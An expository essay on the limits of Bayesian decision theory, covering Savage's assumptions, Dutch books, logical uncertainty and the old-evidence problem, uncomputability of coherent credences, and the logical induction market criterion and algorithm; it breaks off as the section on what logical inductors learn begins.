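# Where standard Bayesian decision theory breaks down: costly computation, other agents and self-reference

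## Standard Bayesian decision theory and what it takes for granted

Bayesian decision theory is the standard account of how a rational agent should form beliefs and choose actions under uncertainty. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. It holds degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, revises them by a fixed rule when it gets new evidence, and takes the action that its beliefs imply will have the best results on average. The ingredients go back to the eighteenth century, when Thomas Bayes wrote about evidence and Daniel Bernoulli wrote about the value of gambles. Most later work builds on the version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954), in which the American statistician Leonard Savage derived the theory from a handful of conditions on preference.

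The theory suits a gambler at a roulette wheel much better than it suits agents that lack the time to finish a calculation, have only false theories of the world, or face others who can anticipate their reasoning. Most of these difficulties come from assumptions Savage made openly, and some already bothered him.

### Beliefs, evidence and choice

An agent's credence in a statement is its degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent when they obey the probability axioms: none is negative, a statement that must be true gets 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible statements is true equals the sum of the credences in each. If an agent's credences are coherent, it has the same credence in logically equivalent statements.

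Savage described a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a full description of whatever the agent is unsure about, a consequence is anything that may happen to the agent, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, still in its shell. Breaking the sixth egg straight into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first leaves a saucer to wash in either state. Thoma notes that a table with acts as rows and states as columns has been the usual way to set out a decision ever since.

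In an example from Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015), someone with an appointment can walk and arrive a little late, or take a bus and arrive early or very late depending on the traffic. To choose between these options using a table, the agent needs numbers. The table's entries are utilities, which measure how good each consequence is for the agent.

| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
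|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | −2 | 1 |
| Walk | −1 | −1 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of these values weighted by the credences in the states:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(act, state), summed over all the states.

If the agent's credence in heavy traffic is 0.5, the expected utility of taking the bus is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. Walking has a utility of −1 whatever happens, so the agent should take the bus. If the credence in heavy traffic is p, the expected utility of the bus is 1 − 3p, which is higher than that of walking as long as p is below two thirds.

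Now add a radio to Bradley's example. Suppose the station warns of delays on 80% of the days when traffic is heavy and on 20% of the days when it is light. Bayes' rule gives the credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

A warning has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the credence in heavy traffic after hearing one is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which is above two thirds. The bus is now worth −1.4, so the agent should walk. If the radio gives no warning, the credence falls to 0.2 and the bus is worth 0.4.

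Savage would have treated this as a single decision, in which the agent chooses a plan before the broadcast, such as "walk if there is a warning, otherwise take the bus". That plan has an expected utility of −0.3, better than the −0.5 of taking the bus regardless. The difference of 0.2 is the expected value to the agent of hearing the broadcast.

### Two arguments for the theory

Savage justified having numerical credences, and averaging in this way, with a representation theorem, a proof that preferences of a certain shape can always be written as comparisons of expected utility. He laid down seven postulates about preferences between acts. One requires the agent to rank all acts in an order without cycles. Another rests on what he called the sure-thing principle. For example, if a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republican will win the next election, and would also buy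 it knowing that the Democrat will win, he should buy it without knowing who will win. A more technical postulate requires, roughly, that the agent can divide the world into events as improbable as it likes, for instance by imagining long runs of coin tosses. Together, the seven postulates imply that the agent ranks acts as if it had one set of coherent credences and a utility scale and compared expected utilities. The credences are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. As the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* points out, expected utility serves to assess choices, and the agent need not calculate it or even have the concept.

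The Dutch book argument links credences to bets. In Hajek's example, someone whose credence in heads is one half will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the coin lands heads. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee it a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has credence 0.51 in both a statement and its negation, so it will pay $1.02 for a pair of tickets of which exactly one pays out $1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this argument to defend the probability axioms, and David Lewis extended it to updating, according to *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013). An example in Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, shows how the extension works. An agent has credence 0.2 in E and credence 0.5 in S given E, but would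 have credence 0.6 in S after learning E. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for 2 cents that pays 10 cents if E is true. He also buys from the agent, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if S is true, with the sale cancelled if E is false. If E turns out true, he sells the second ticket back for 60 cents, so the agent gains 8 cents on the first ticket and loses 10 on the second. If E turns out false, the agent loses the 2 cents it paid for the first ticket. The agent therefore loses 2 cents in either case, and the bookmaker needs no information about S or E that the agent lacks.

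Neither argument is conclusive. Ramsey raised the point about betting only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a long dispute over what he meant to prove by it. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, adds that the theorems about updating depend on substantial assumptions about which evidence might arrive. The economist Ken Binmore objects to the set-up itself, which requires the agent always to be ready to take one side or the other of any bet. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), he doubts that any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound to do that.

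Even if both arguments are sound, they establish only that an agent should be consistent. A perfectly coherent agent can still be almost certain that the moon is hollow. Savage accepted this. He wanted postulates with which "to police my own decisions for consistency". According to Binmore, he used them that way when Maurice Allais showed him in Paris that his choices between gambles violated his own theory, and he changed his answers.

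### Three assumptions

The theory assumes that thinking takes no time or effort. Savage noticed the problem in the example of a person who can win a prize by guessing which of two eggs is good. The guess should be the same for a penny as for a dollar, yet nobody would think very hard for a penny. He proposed "deliberately pretending that consideration costs the person nothing", and conceded that this is far from the truth in complicated situations. He also considered treating calculation as one more act to decide on. He had not explored this carefully, but he suspected that it leads to an endless regress, presumably because deciding how long to calculate takes calculation too.

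The theory also assumes that mathematical reasoning takes no time or effort. Savage noted that his agent cannot be uncertain about any mathematical statement that a calculation would settle, so it could produce the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand. The assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs is called logical omniscience. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) identifies it as the specific shortcoming of Bayesian decision theory that the paper aims to fix.

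The theory also assumes that the agent's hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of the world it considers, includes the true one. This assumption is called realizability. Bayes' rule can only redistribute credence within that class. If P(H) is 0 in the formula above, P(H | E) is also 0, and Savage remarked that no evidence can then make H credible.

A reassuring result in Savage's book depends on realizability. It applies to an agent that divides the possibilities into hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and gives each some positive credence. The agent's observations are independent and identically distributed given any one hypothesis, and no two hypotheses predict the same distribution. Savage proved that, with enough observations, the agent will almost certainly end up with nearly all its credence on the true hypothesis. Two agents who start with very different credences will therefore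 come to agree, as long as both gave the true hypothesis some positive credence. The theory also requires the agent to have a definite credence in every hypothesis. Theorists who find that too demanding sometimes replace the single probability distribution with a credal set, which is a closed convex set of distributions.

Finally, payoffs must not depend on how the agent reasons. In the bus table, each number depends only on the act and the state. Bradley explains that for this, Savage needed the states to be causally and probabilistically independent of the act, and each consequence to be equally desirable in whichever state it comes about. These conditions fail fairly often in ordinary life. For example, people with fire insurance take less care, so buying a policy makes a fire more likely. In principle, we can fix this by describing the states in finer detail, including whatever connects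 the policy to the fire, but Bradley warns that this can be very hard in practice.

A less obvious part of the assumption is that an act's outcome does not depend on how the agent chose it. An umbrella keeps off the same amount of rain whether its owner studied the forecast or guessed. The assumption fails when somebody has predicted the choice and acted on the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor decides how much money to put in a box by forecasting what the agent will do. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that game theory is full of such cases, because each player faces others who are trying to predict what that player will do.

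### Small worlds and large ones

Savage used two proverbs to explain the limits of his own theory. "Look before you leap" stands for choosing a complete plan in advance, as in the radio example, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" stands for leaving decisions until later. Following the first proverb literally would mean considering every possible policy for the rest of one's life, in every detail, and choosing one today. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond what a person can do. He thought that people couldn't plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way.

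A simple count supports his claim. If an agent is deciding whether to catch a bus, and one radio report may or may not come first, there are two acts and four possible plans. With five such reports, there are 32 patterns the agent might hear, and so 2³² plans, which is more than four billion.

Savage's solution was to apply the theory to "small worlds", simplified problems that leave out most distinctions and are small enough to survey completely. *Making decisions in large worlds*, another paper by Binmore, uses the proverbs to define a world as small if it is always feasible to look before leaping, and large if it contains bridges that nobody can cross before coming to them. Savage could give no rule for choosing a good small world and believed the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

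He did find one way for it to go wrong. His character Jones is deciding whether to buy a convertible, and the simple analysis treats owning the car as a consequence with a fixed value. But how much Jones will enjoy the car depends on whether he gets his long holiday somewhere warm. Suppose his credence in the holiday is 0.5, and the convertible is worth 3 to him if he gets it and 1 if he does not. A ticket that wins the car if the holiday happens then has an expected utility of 1.5, and a ticket that wins it if the holiday falls through has an expected utility of 0.5. Anyone who assumes the car has a fixed value will conclude from this three-to-one ratio that Jones has a credence of 0.75 in the holiday. In Savage's general formula, the inferred credence in an event is the true credence times the value of the prize given that event, divided by the prize's average value, here 0.5 × 3 / 2. Savage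 called a small world that satisfies all seven postulates but yields the wrong probabilities in this way a pseudo-microcosm. He felt that the danger of being misled by one was remote, but he admitted that he had no practical test for telling one from a real microcosm.

Binmore reads Savage as confining Bayesian decision theory to small worlds, and quotes him as calling its use outside them "utterly ridiculous". Binmore thinks modern economists are badly wrong to apply it everywhere. The quotation overstates the passage, since Savage was talking about planning a whole life, and he went on to defend "look before you leap" as the right principle to study. Still, Binmore seems right on the main point, because Savage offered no account of what to do when a problem is too big to survey. Bradley thinks expected utility theory is essentially correct for an agent that has thought everything through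 and reached a definite judgment on every relevant matter. For everyone else, he argues, the theory is inapplicable rather than false.

### Games, programs and proofs

Binmore counts a game as a small world almost by definition. A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff, given the other players' strategies or the player's beliefs about them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

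Some games have an equilibrium only if players can randomise. Suppose two people each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Either player loses if the other foresees their choice. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, showing heads with probability one half. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise.

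The most famous game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent (cooperate with the other suspect) or inform (defect). The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the row player has a credence of p that the other player will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever p is, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would do better if both cooperated. The calculation uses the same p for both rows, which assumes that the player's own choice has no bearing on what the other does.

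When the players are programs, or when an agent reasons about itself, decision theory also needs some ideas from logic. A function is computable if some program, given any input, stops after finitely many steps with the right answer. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so a computable function may be impossible to calculate in practice. Some functions are not computable at all. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. If such a program existed, another program could use it to predict its own run and then do the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops", so the prediction would be wrong.

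A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules, so a program can check it. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, covering zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction is the principle that if something holds for zero, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so claims such as "this program outputs 1" and "this statement has a proof" become statements of arithmetic. If a program stops with a given output, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, because the proof can follow the run step by step. But if the axioms are consistent, some programs run forever and Peano arithmetic can't prove that they do. Otherwise we could settle Turing's question about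 any program by searching through all the proofs until we found one showing that it stops or that it never does.

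## Probabilities for mathematical statements nobody has settled

Suppose an agent can choose either 0.6 for certain or a payment equal to the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Oesterheld and colleagues use this choice to show a limit of Bayesian decision theory. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so a logically omniscient agent knows it, and its credence that the digit is 1 must be exactly 1 or exactly 0. It should take the digit if that credence is 1 and the 0.6 if it is 0. An agent that doesn't know the digit gets no guidance from the theory except to calculate it. Known methods would need at least about 10^100 steps, more than all the computers on Earth together could complete in the lifetime of the universe.

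Taking the 0.6 seems clearly right. The digits of pi look like tosses of a fair coin, and nobody has a quick way to guess remote ones better than chance. With a credence of one half, the digit is worth 0.5, which is less than 0.6. This is an ordinary expected utility calculation that conflicts with the standard theory only in the credence it uses.

Mathematicians often face logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement that already follows from what one knows. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of a very large number N that nobody has tested for divisors. A reasonable credence that N is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100, although nothing about the number is random. Mathematicians also have opinions about conjectures. Yuan mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which was open when he wrote and which mathematicians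 proved with AI in November 2026. If the proof needs only axioms that a coherent agent already accepted, the agent's credence was 1 all along, and the agent learned nothing from the proof. The question of P versus NP, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in early December 2026. If standard axioms settle the question, anyone with a credence of 0.9 that the answer is no is incoherent, but the theory provides no way to decide whether to move to 1 or to 0.

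Savage returned to the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), asking whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking or whether the attempt would lead to paradox. In his response, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that the difficulty arises whenever an agent has not noticed that one statement follows from others.

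### Mercury's orbit

Assuming logical omniscience causes problems even though most decisions depend on facts about the world and not on theorems. Garber showed in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that the assumption also undermines the Bayesian account of ordinary scientific evidence.

The point at which Mercury passes closest to the Sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next, and Newton's theory could not explain all of the shift. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that his new theory of gravity accounted for it. Einstein offered this as an argument for the theory. Yet the philosopher Clark Glymour noticed that, according to Bayes' rule, it could not have been one. Let T be the theory and E the shift. Everyone already knew E, so P(E) = 1. It follows that P(E | T) = 1 as well, and

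P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E) = P(T).

The evidence does not change the credence in T. Copernicus and Newton also argued from observations that were already known when they wrote, so the problem affects some of the most famous arguments in science.

One possible answer is that the shift in Mercury's orbit would have raised the credence in Einstein's theory if the shift had not already been known. Garber was willing to accept something like this as an explanation of why we still call the shift good evidence for the theory. But it doesn't explain why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915. Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned that his equations entailed the shift. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known that as soon as he wrote the equations down, and his first credence in the theory would have reflected it.

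The statistician I. J. Good had suggested letting credences change through thought alone. As Garber reads this proposal, an agent that discovers that T entails E should set P(E | T) to 1 and then adjust its other credences to restore coherence. This fails for Mercury because E was already certain, so P(E | T) was already 1 and there is nothing to adjust. Even when E is uncertain, the rule doesn't determine whether the credence in T should rise, fall or stay the same.

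Garber treated "T entails E" as a separate statement with no internal structure, which the agent could update on by Bayes' rule like any other new information. He compared Bayesian theory to a hand-held calculator that a scientist uses on a particular problem, entering only the statements relevant to it. The possible states are then all assignments of true or false to those statements, including some that are logically impossible. An agent can be coherent over these states with any credence in "T entails E". To connect this statement with its meaning, Garber also required the agent's credence in E to be 1 given that T is true and that T entails E.

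In his numerical example, the agent is already certain of E and has these credences:

| | T entails E | T does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Its credence in T starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When it discovers the entailment, only the first column remains, and its credence in T rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

The same thing happens within mathematics. In the discussion under Yuan's post, David Corfield, who has written on Bayesian reasoning in mathematics, imagines someone who is 50% sure of a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the right area for a flat ring. The person already knew the ring's area, but not that the formula would produce it. If the person's prior credence that the formula is wrong but passes this test was 0.1, their credence that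 it is right should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

But the increase depends on the numbers chosen. Learning of the entailment raises the agent's credence in T only if the agent thought the entailment more likely if T was true than if T was false. In Garber's table these probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.17. He admitted that he could find no illuminating general account of when an agent ought to think this. His added condition is also weak, since it would still hold if "T entails E" meant merely "T and E". One could add further conditions, such as that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, but Garber noted that each one moves the agent back towards omniscience.

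Later writers extended the approach to theories that explain old evidence without entailing it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these extensions are either unsound or poorly motivated. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach and holds that orthodox Bayesian theory already had a straightforward answer. Garber's diagnosis is more convincing than his remedy. Einstein did learn something mathematical in 1915, whatever the right formula is.

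### Why no program can be coherent

A program with enough time would calculate the digit of pi, but coherence in general requires more than computing power.

If a coherent agent gives credence 1 to the axioms of Peano arithmetic, its other credences must come from a probability distribution over models of the axioms, which are mathematical structures in which all the axioms hold. The agent's credence in a statement is the probability that the statement is true in a model drawn at random from that distribution. Yuan tentatively credits this theorem to the logician Haim Gaifman.

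Peano arithmetic has many models besides the familiar whole numbers, so the agent can still be uncertain about statements that are true in some models and false in others. But a provable statement is true in every model, so it must get probability 1, and a refutable statement (one whose negation is provable) must get probability 0. Peano arithmetic can prove what any given digit of pi is, so a coherent agent cannot have a credence of one half in a claim about that digit's value.

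Suppose a program could calculate credences like these for every statement, to any desired accuracy. We could then build a sorting program that calculates a statement's credence to within a quarter and outputs "yes" if the result is above one half and "no" otherwise. It would output "yes" for every provable statement and "no" for every refutable one, and its output for the rest would not matter.

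No such sorting program can exist if Peano arithmetic is consistent. If one did, we could number all programs and write a new one, D, that takes a number n and runs the sorting program on the statement "program n, given the input n, outputs 1". D outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". D has some number d, so we can run it on d, and the statement is then "D, given d, outputs 1". If the sorting program answers "yes", D outputs 0. We can prove this in Peano arithmetic by writing out the steps of the run, so the statement is refutable and the answer should have been "no". If the sorting program answers "no", D outputs 1, so the statement is provable in the same way and the answer should have been "yes".

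The argument holds even if the program has unlimited time and memory. So although a faster computer would let an agent bet correctly on more digits of pi, no computer could give it coherent credences in all the statements of arithmetic.

### Truth instead of proof

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of inductive reasoning to use a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and to assign probabilities that a machine could use to learn from data. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines how far a theory can meet both demands.

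They start from a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. It takes the language of arithmetic and adds symbols for empirical matters, such as a predicate that could stand for "the nth swan is white". It has three axioms:

- Every statement that is true however we interpret the empirical symbols gets 1. The arithmetical symbols always refer to the ordinary whole numbers, so every truth of arithmetic gets 1, whether or not anyone can prove it.
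- If two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of the credences in each.
- The credence that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the credence that at least one of the numbers up to n has it.

Credences that satisfy these three axioms are not even arithmetically definable, which makes them much further from computable than credences that only have to be coherent with Peano arithmetic. A set of numbers is arithmetically definable if some formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the numbers in it. Every computable set is definable, and so are many uncomputable sets, such as the set of code numbers of programs that eventually stop.

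The proof uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the code numbers of the true statements of arithmetic. With such a formula we could write a statement that amounts to "this statement is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. By the first axiom, every true arithmetical statement has credence 1, and every false one has credence 0 because its negation is true. If a formula of arithmetic defined the credences, the formula "x is the code of an arithmetical statement with credence 1" would therefore pick out exactly the codes of the true statements, contradicting Tarski's theorem.

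Gaifman and Snir knew about this and proposed to call credences definable if a formula defines them for simple empirical statements, which contain no "for all" or "there exists" and nothing from arithmetic except names of numbers. The credences in these statements determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the reason for including arithmetic, which was to have usable credences in more complicated statements. The objection seems fair, because an agent gains little from knowing that the other credences are fixed if it has no way to find them.

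Mercier and colleagues trace the problem to the third axiom. Some programs run forever although Peano arithmetic cannot prove that they do. For every n, Peano arithmetic can prove that such a program does not stop within n steps, so the credence that it stops within n steps is 0. By the third axiom, the credence that it ever stops is the limit of these zeros, which is also 0. The agent must therefore be certain that the program never stops, even though this does not follow from the agent's axioms. Repeating this reasoning for more complicated statements forces the credence in every arithmetical statement to be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Dropping the third axiom alone would not help, because they show that the other two imply it as long as every interpretation is about the same fixed list of objects.

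Mercier and colleagues therefore replace truth with proof. In the weaker version, a statement gets credence 1 if it is provable from Peano arithmetic, extended to cover the empirical symbols. If the axioms prove that two statements cannot both hold, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of their credences. Definable credences of this kind exist. One way to construct them is to go through all statements in order, accept each one unless those already accepted refute it, and accept its negation if they do. Accepted statements get credence 1 and all others get 0. An agent whose initial credences are all 1 or 0 cannot learn by Bayes' rule, so the researchers build several such lists from different empirical starting points and take a weighted average of the credences. The averaged credences do change with evidence.

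The resulting credences are limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm approaches them in the long run but its output never shows how close it is. It can provisionally accept a statement because it has found no refutation, then reject it after a billion steps when it finds one. Statisticians also use methods that are correct only in the long run, but they usually know something about how fast the error shrinks. These credences come with no comparable guarantee, and Mercier and colleagues conclude that they are as useless to finite beings as undefinable ones.

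It is also provably impossible for an algorithm to approach every credence from below, giving useful lower bounds such as "at least 0.7" along the way. If we ran such an algorithm on a statement and on its negation, we could calculate both credences to any accuracy, because they add up to 1 and so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other.

The weaker axioms don't help the agent choosing between 0.6 and a digit of pi, because the digit's value is still provable and the agent's credence about it must therefore still be 0 or 1.

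### Can the theory serve as an ideal?

A Bayesian may answer that none of this counts against the theory, because it describes ideal agents that the rest of us should try to approximate. Bradley accepts the first half of this but wants a separate account of how agents with limited time and skill ought to reason, as opposed to a psychological description of how they do.

An ideal is a useful guide only if getting closer to it is an improvement, and it is not obvious what "closer" means here. Suppose an agent has a credence of one half in each of a thousand statements of the form "this remote binary digit of pi is 1". None of these credences matches the ideal agent's. If the agent changes them all to 1, and the digits behave like coin tosses, about half of its credences will be exactly right. But it will also turn down a sure 0.6 in favour of a bet that pays 1 if the digit is 1, and such bets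 will pay only about 0.5 on average. A defender of the ideal can reply that the original credences were closer if we measure by average squared error (0.25 against 0.5). That works, but the choice of squared error does not follow from the demand for coherence.

Garber also rejected the idea that ignorance of logic is irrational in a way that ignorance of fact is not. He thought someone who doesn't know the smallest prime above a million (1,000,003) is no more irrational than someone who doesn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

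Another response is to relax the conditions. Garber reports that Hacking and Good proposed judging an agent's coherence relative to what it knows about logic. He objected that such proposals keep little of the mathematics of probability and make the disputed notion of knowledge part of the foundations. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Richard Pettigrew, 2021) returns to the subject. Mercier and colleagues suggest exploring probabilities over "impossible worlds", sets of statements that need not be consistent. Like Garber, they would require only that an agent that has learned both A and "A implies B" can conclude B. This permits logical ignorance but does not determine what an ignorant agent should believe. An agent could satisfy the condition with a credence of 0.5, 0.9 or 0.01 in a claim about the remote digit.

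Oesterheld and colleagues doubt that any theory could tell us in practice what odds to accept on a particular unproved conjecture. They ask only that an agent facing a long series of such choices learn to make them well. By that standard, an agent should eventually bet at even odds on the digits of pi, but it need not do so from the start.

The Dutch book argument supports the same conclusion. Suppose someone pays 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the 10^100th digit is 1, and the digit is 0. The buyer was logically certain to lose. But the bookmaker could not have known whether to sell that ticket or buy it, since he cannot calculate the digit either. The classic Dutch books work for a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent, whereas this one requires knowing the digit, so it is hard to see what the buyer did wrong. Unfortunately, the same defence applies to someone who pays 90 cents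 for a single ticket.

A bookmaker who knows no mathematics can sell that person a ticket on each of a thousand remote digits for 90 cents apiece. If about half of the tickets pay out, he makes about $400, whereas at 50 cents apiece he would roughly break even. Logical induction, a theory published in 2016, builds on this idea. As Yuan explains, it requires only that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited money from the agent without risking unlimited losses.

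## Logical induction: pricing statements in a market of traders

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea of a bookmaker with limited computing power into a general standard for mathematical beliefs, and gave an algorithm whose credences meet that standard.

### The criterion

The theory divides time into days. A deductive process is a program that publishes a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a database could also serve as the deductive process.

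Each day the agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and these prices are its credences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent has to buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at the listed price. Pₙ(φ) is the price of sentence φ on day n.

A trader is a program that bets against these prices. On day n it must output a trading strategy, and the number of steps this takes can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The strategy is a formula that uses the prices through day n to calculate how many shares to buy or sell. It doesn't have to take into account what any sentence means. For example, a trader can buy whichever of φ and "not not φ" has the lower price and sell the other.

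The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices never causes a sudden jump in the orders. This rules out "buy one share below 50 cents, otherwise sell one", but a trader can approximate that rule by gradually shrinking its order as the price nears 50 cents.

Deciding whether a trader is winning takes care, because many of its shares will be in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every way of labelling all sentences true or false that is consistent with the list published so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". I'll call these plausible worlds.

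In each plausible world, the trader's cash and shares have a definite total value. A trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

Under this way of counting, a trader gains by spotting inconsistent prices even when no share ever pays out. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

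A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. A market can make any finite number of mistakes and still satisfy the criterion. If someone reset all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23 and changed no other day's prices, it would still be a logical inductor. So an agent can pay 90 cents for one ticket on a digit of pi without violating the criterion, but it can't keep doing so forever.

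### A trader who profits from a pattern

Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input number, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this general claim. It can still prove the claim for each particular input by tracing the program's steps. Let φₙ be the sentence "given n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Suppose the proof of φₙ appears on day 2ⁿ and, for every n, the market prices φₙ at 80 cents on day n.

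A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, and then buy the next share:

| Day of purchase | Sentence | Day of proof | Total profit by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ₁ | 2 | $0.20 |
| 2 | φ₂ | 4 | $0.40 |
| 4 | φ₄ | 16 | $0.60 |
| 16 | φ₁₆ | 65,536 | $0.80 |

The trader never risks more than 80 cents, and its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the market. A similar trader would exploit any market in which Pₙ(φₙ) kept dropping below some fixed number less than 1, so in a logical inductor Pₙ(φₙ) must approach 1. The same holds for any list of provable sentences that an efficient program can write out, however long their proofs are. The proof of φₙ arrives on day 2ⁿ, but the agent eventually learns to be nearly certain of φₙ by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking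 enough of them.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. The trader's fifth purchase pays off on day 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. A cleverer trader would profit sooner, but the criterion doesn't limit how long the wait can be.

### The algorithm

To satisfy the criterion, an algorithm must prevent infinitely many traders from exploiting its prices, all at once. It must also set prices that depend on the traders' orders, which in turn depend on the prices.

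The algorithm starts by listing the traders. No program can determine in general which other programs run in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops the program if it exceeds the number of steps the polynomial allows. A program that is stopped, or that outputs something other than a strategy, makes no trade that day. The list includes every efficiently computable trader.

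Next, the algorithm caps the traders' losses. It makes a copy of each trader for each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders whenever they could make it lose more than its budget in some plausible world. Without the caps, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel out another's unlimited gains when the algorithm adds their orders together.

It then combines all the copies into one large trader. It multiplies the orders of trader number k with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds them up, including only the first n traders on day n. The combined trader can lose at most $2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, some capped copy of it would too, and its gains would eventually far exceed that $2. The combined trader would then exploit the market as well, so the algorithm only has to set prices that the combined trader can't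 exploit.

Finally, it looks for prices at which this opponent can't gain much. The proof that such prices exist adjusts each price by adding the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices (or subtracting the number it would sell), while keeping every price between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous because the strategies are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it at $1 or sells it for nothing, so it can't profit in any world.

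For example, suppose there is only one sentence, and the combined trader orders 1.2 − 2p shares at price p. The fixed point is 0.6, where it orders nothing. If it orders 2 − p shares instead, it buys at every price, so the fixed point is 1. At that price it pays a dollar for each share and can't profit, because a share is never worth more than a dollar.

The algorithm approximates the fixed point by trying one set of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever the truth turns out to be. The combined trader's total gain therefore stays below a dollar, so neither it nor any other trader exploits the market.

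Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for the algorithm's running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. Elsewhere they describe the running time as "abysmal". They designed the algorithm to prove that a computable agent can meet the criterion, not for practical use.

### What the prices learn

The following theorems hold for every logical inductor, not just the one this algorithm produces. Most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the theorem were false.

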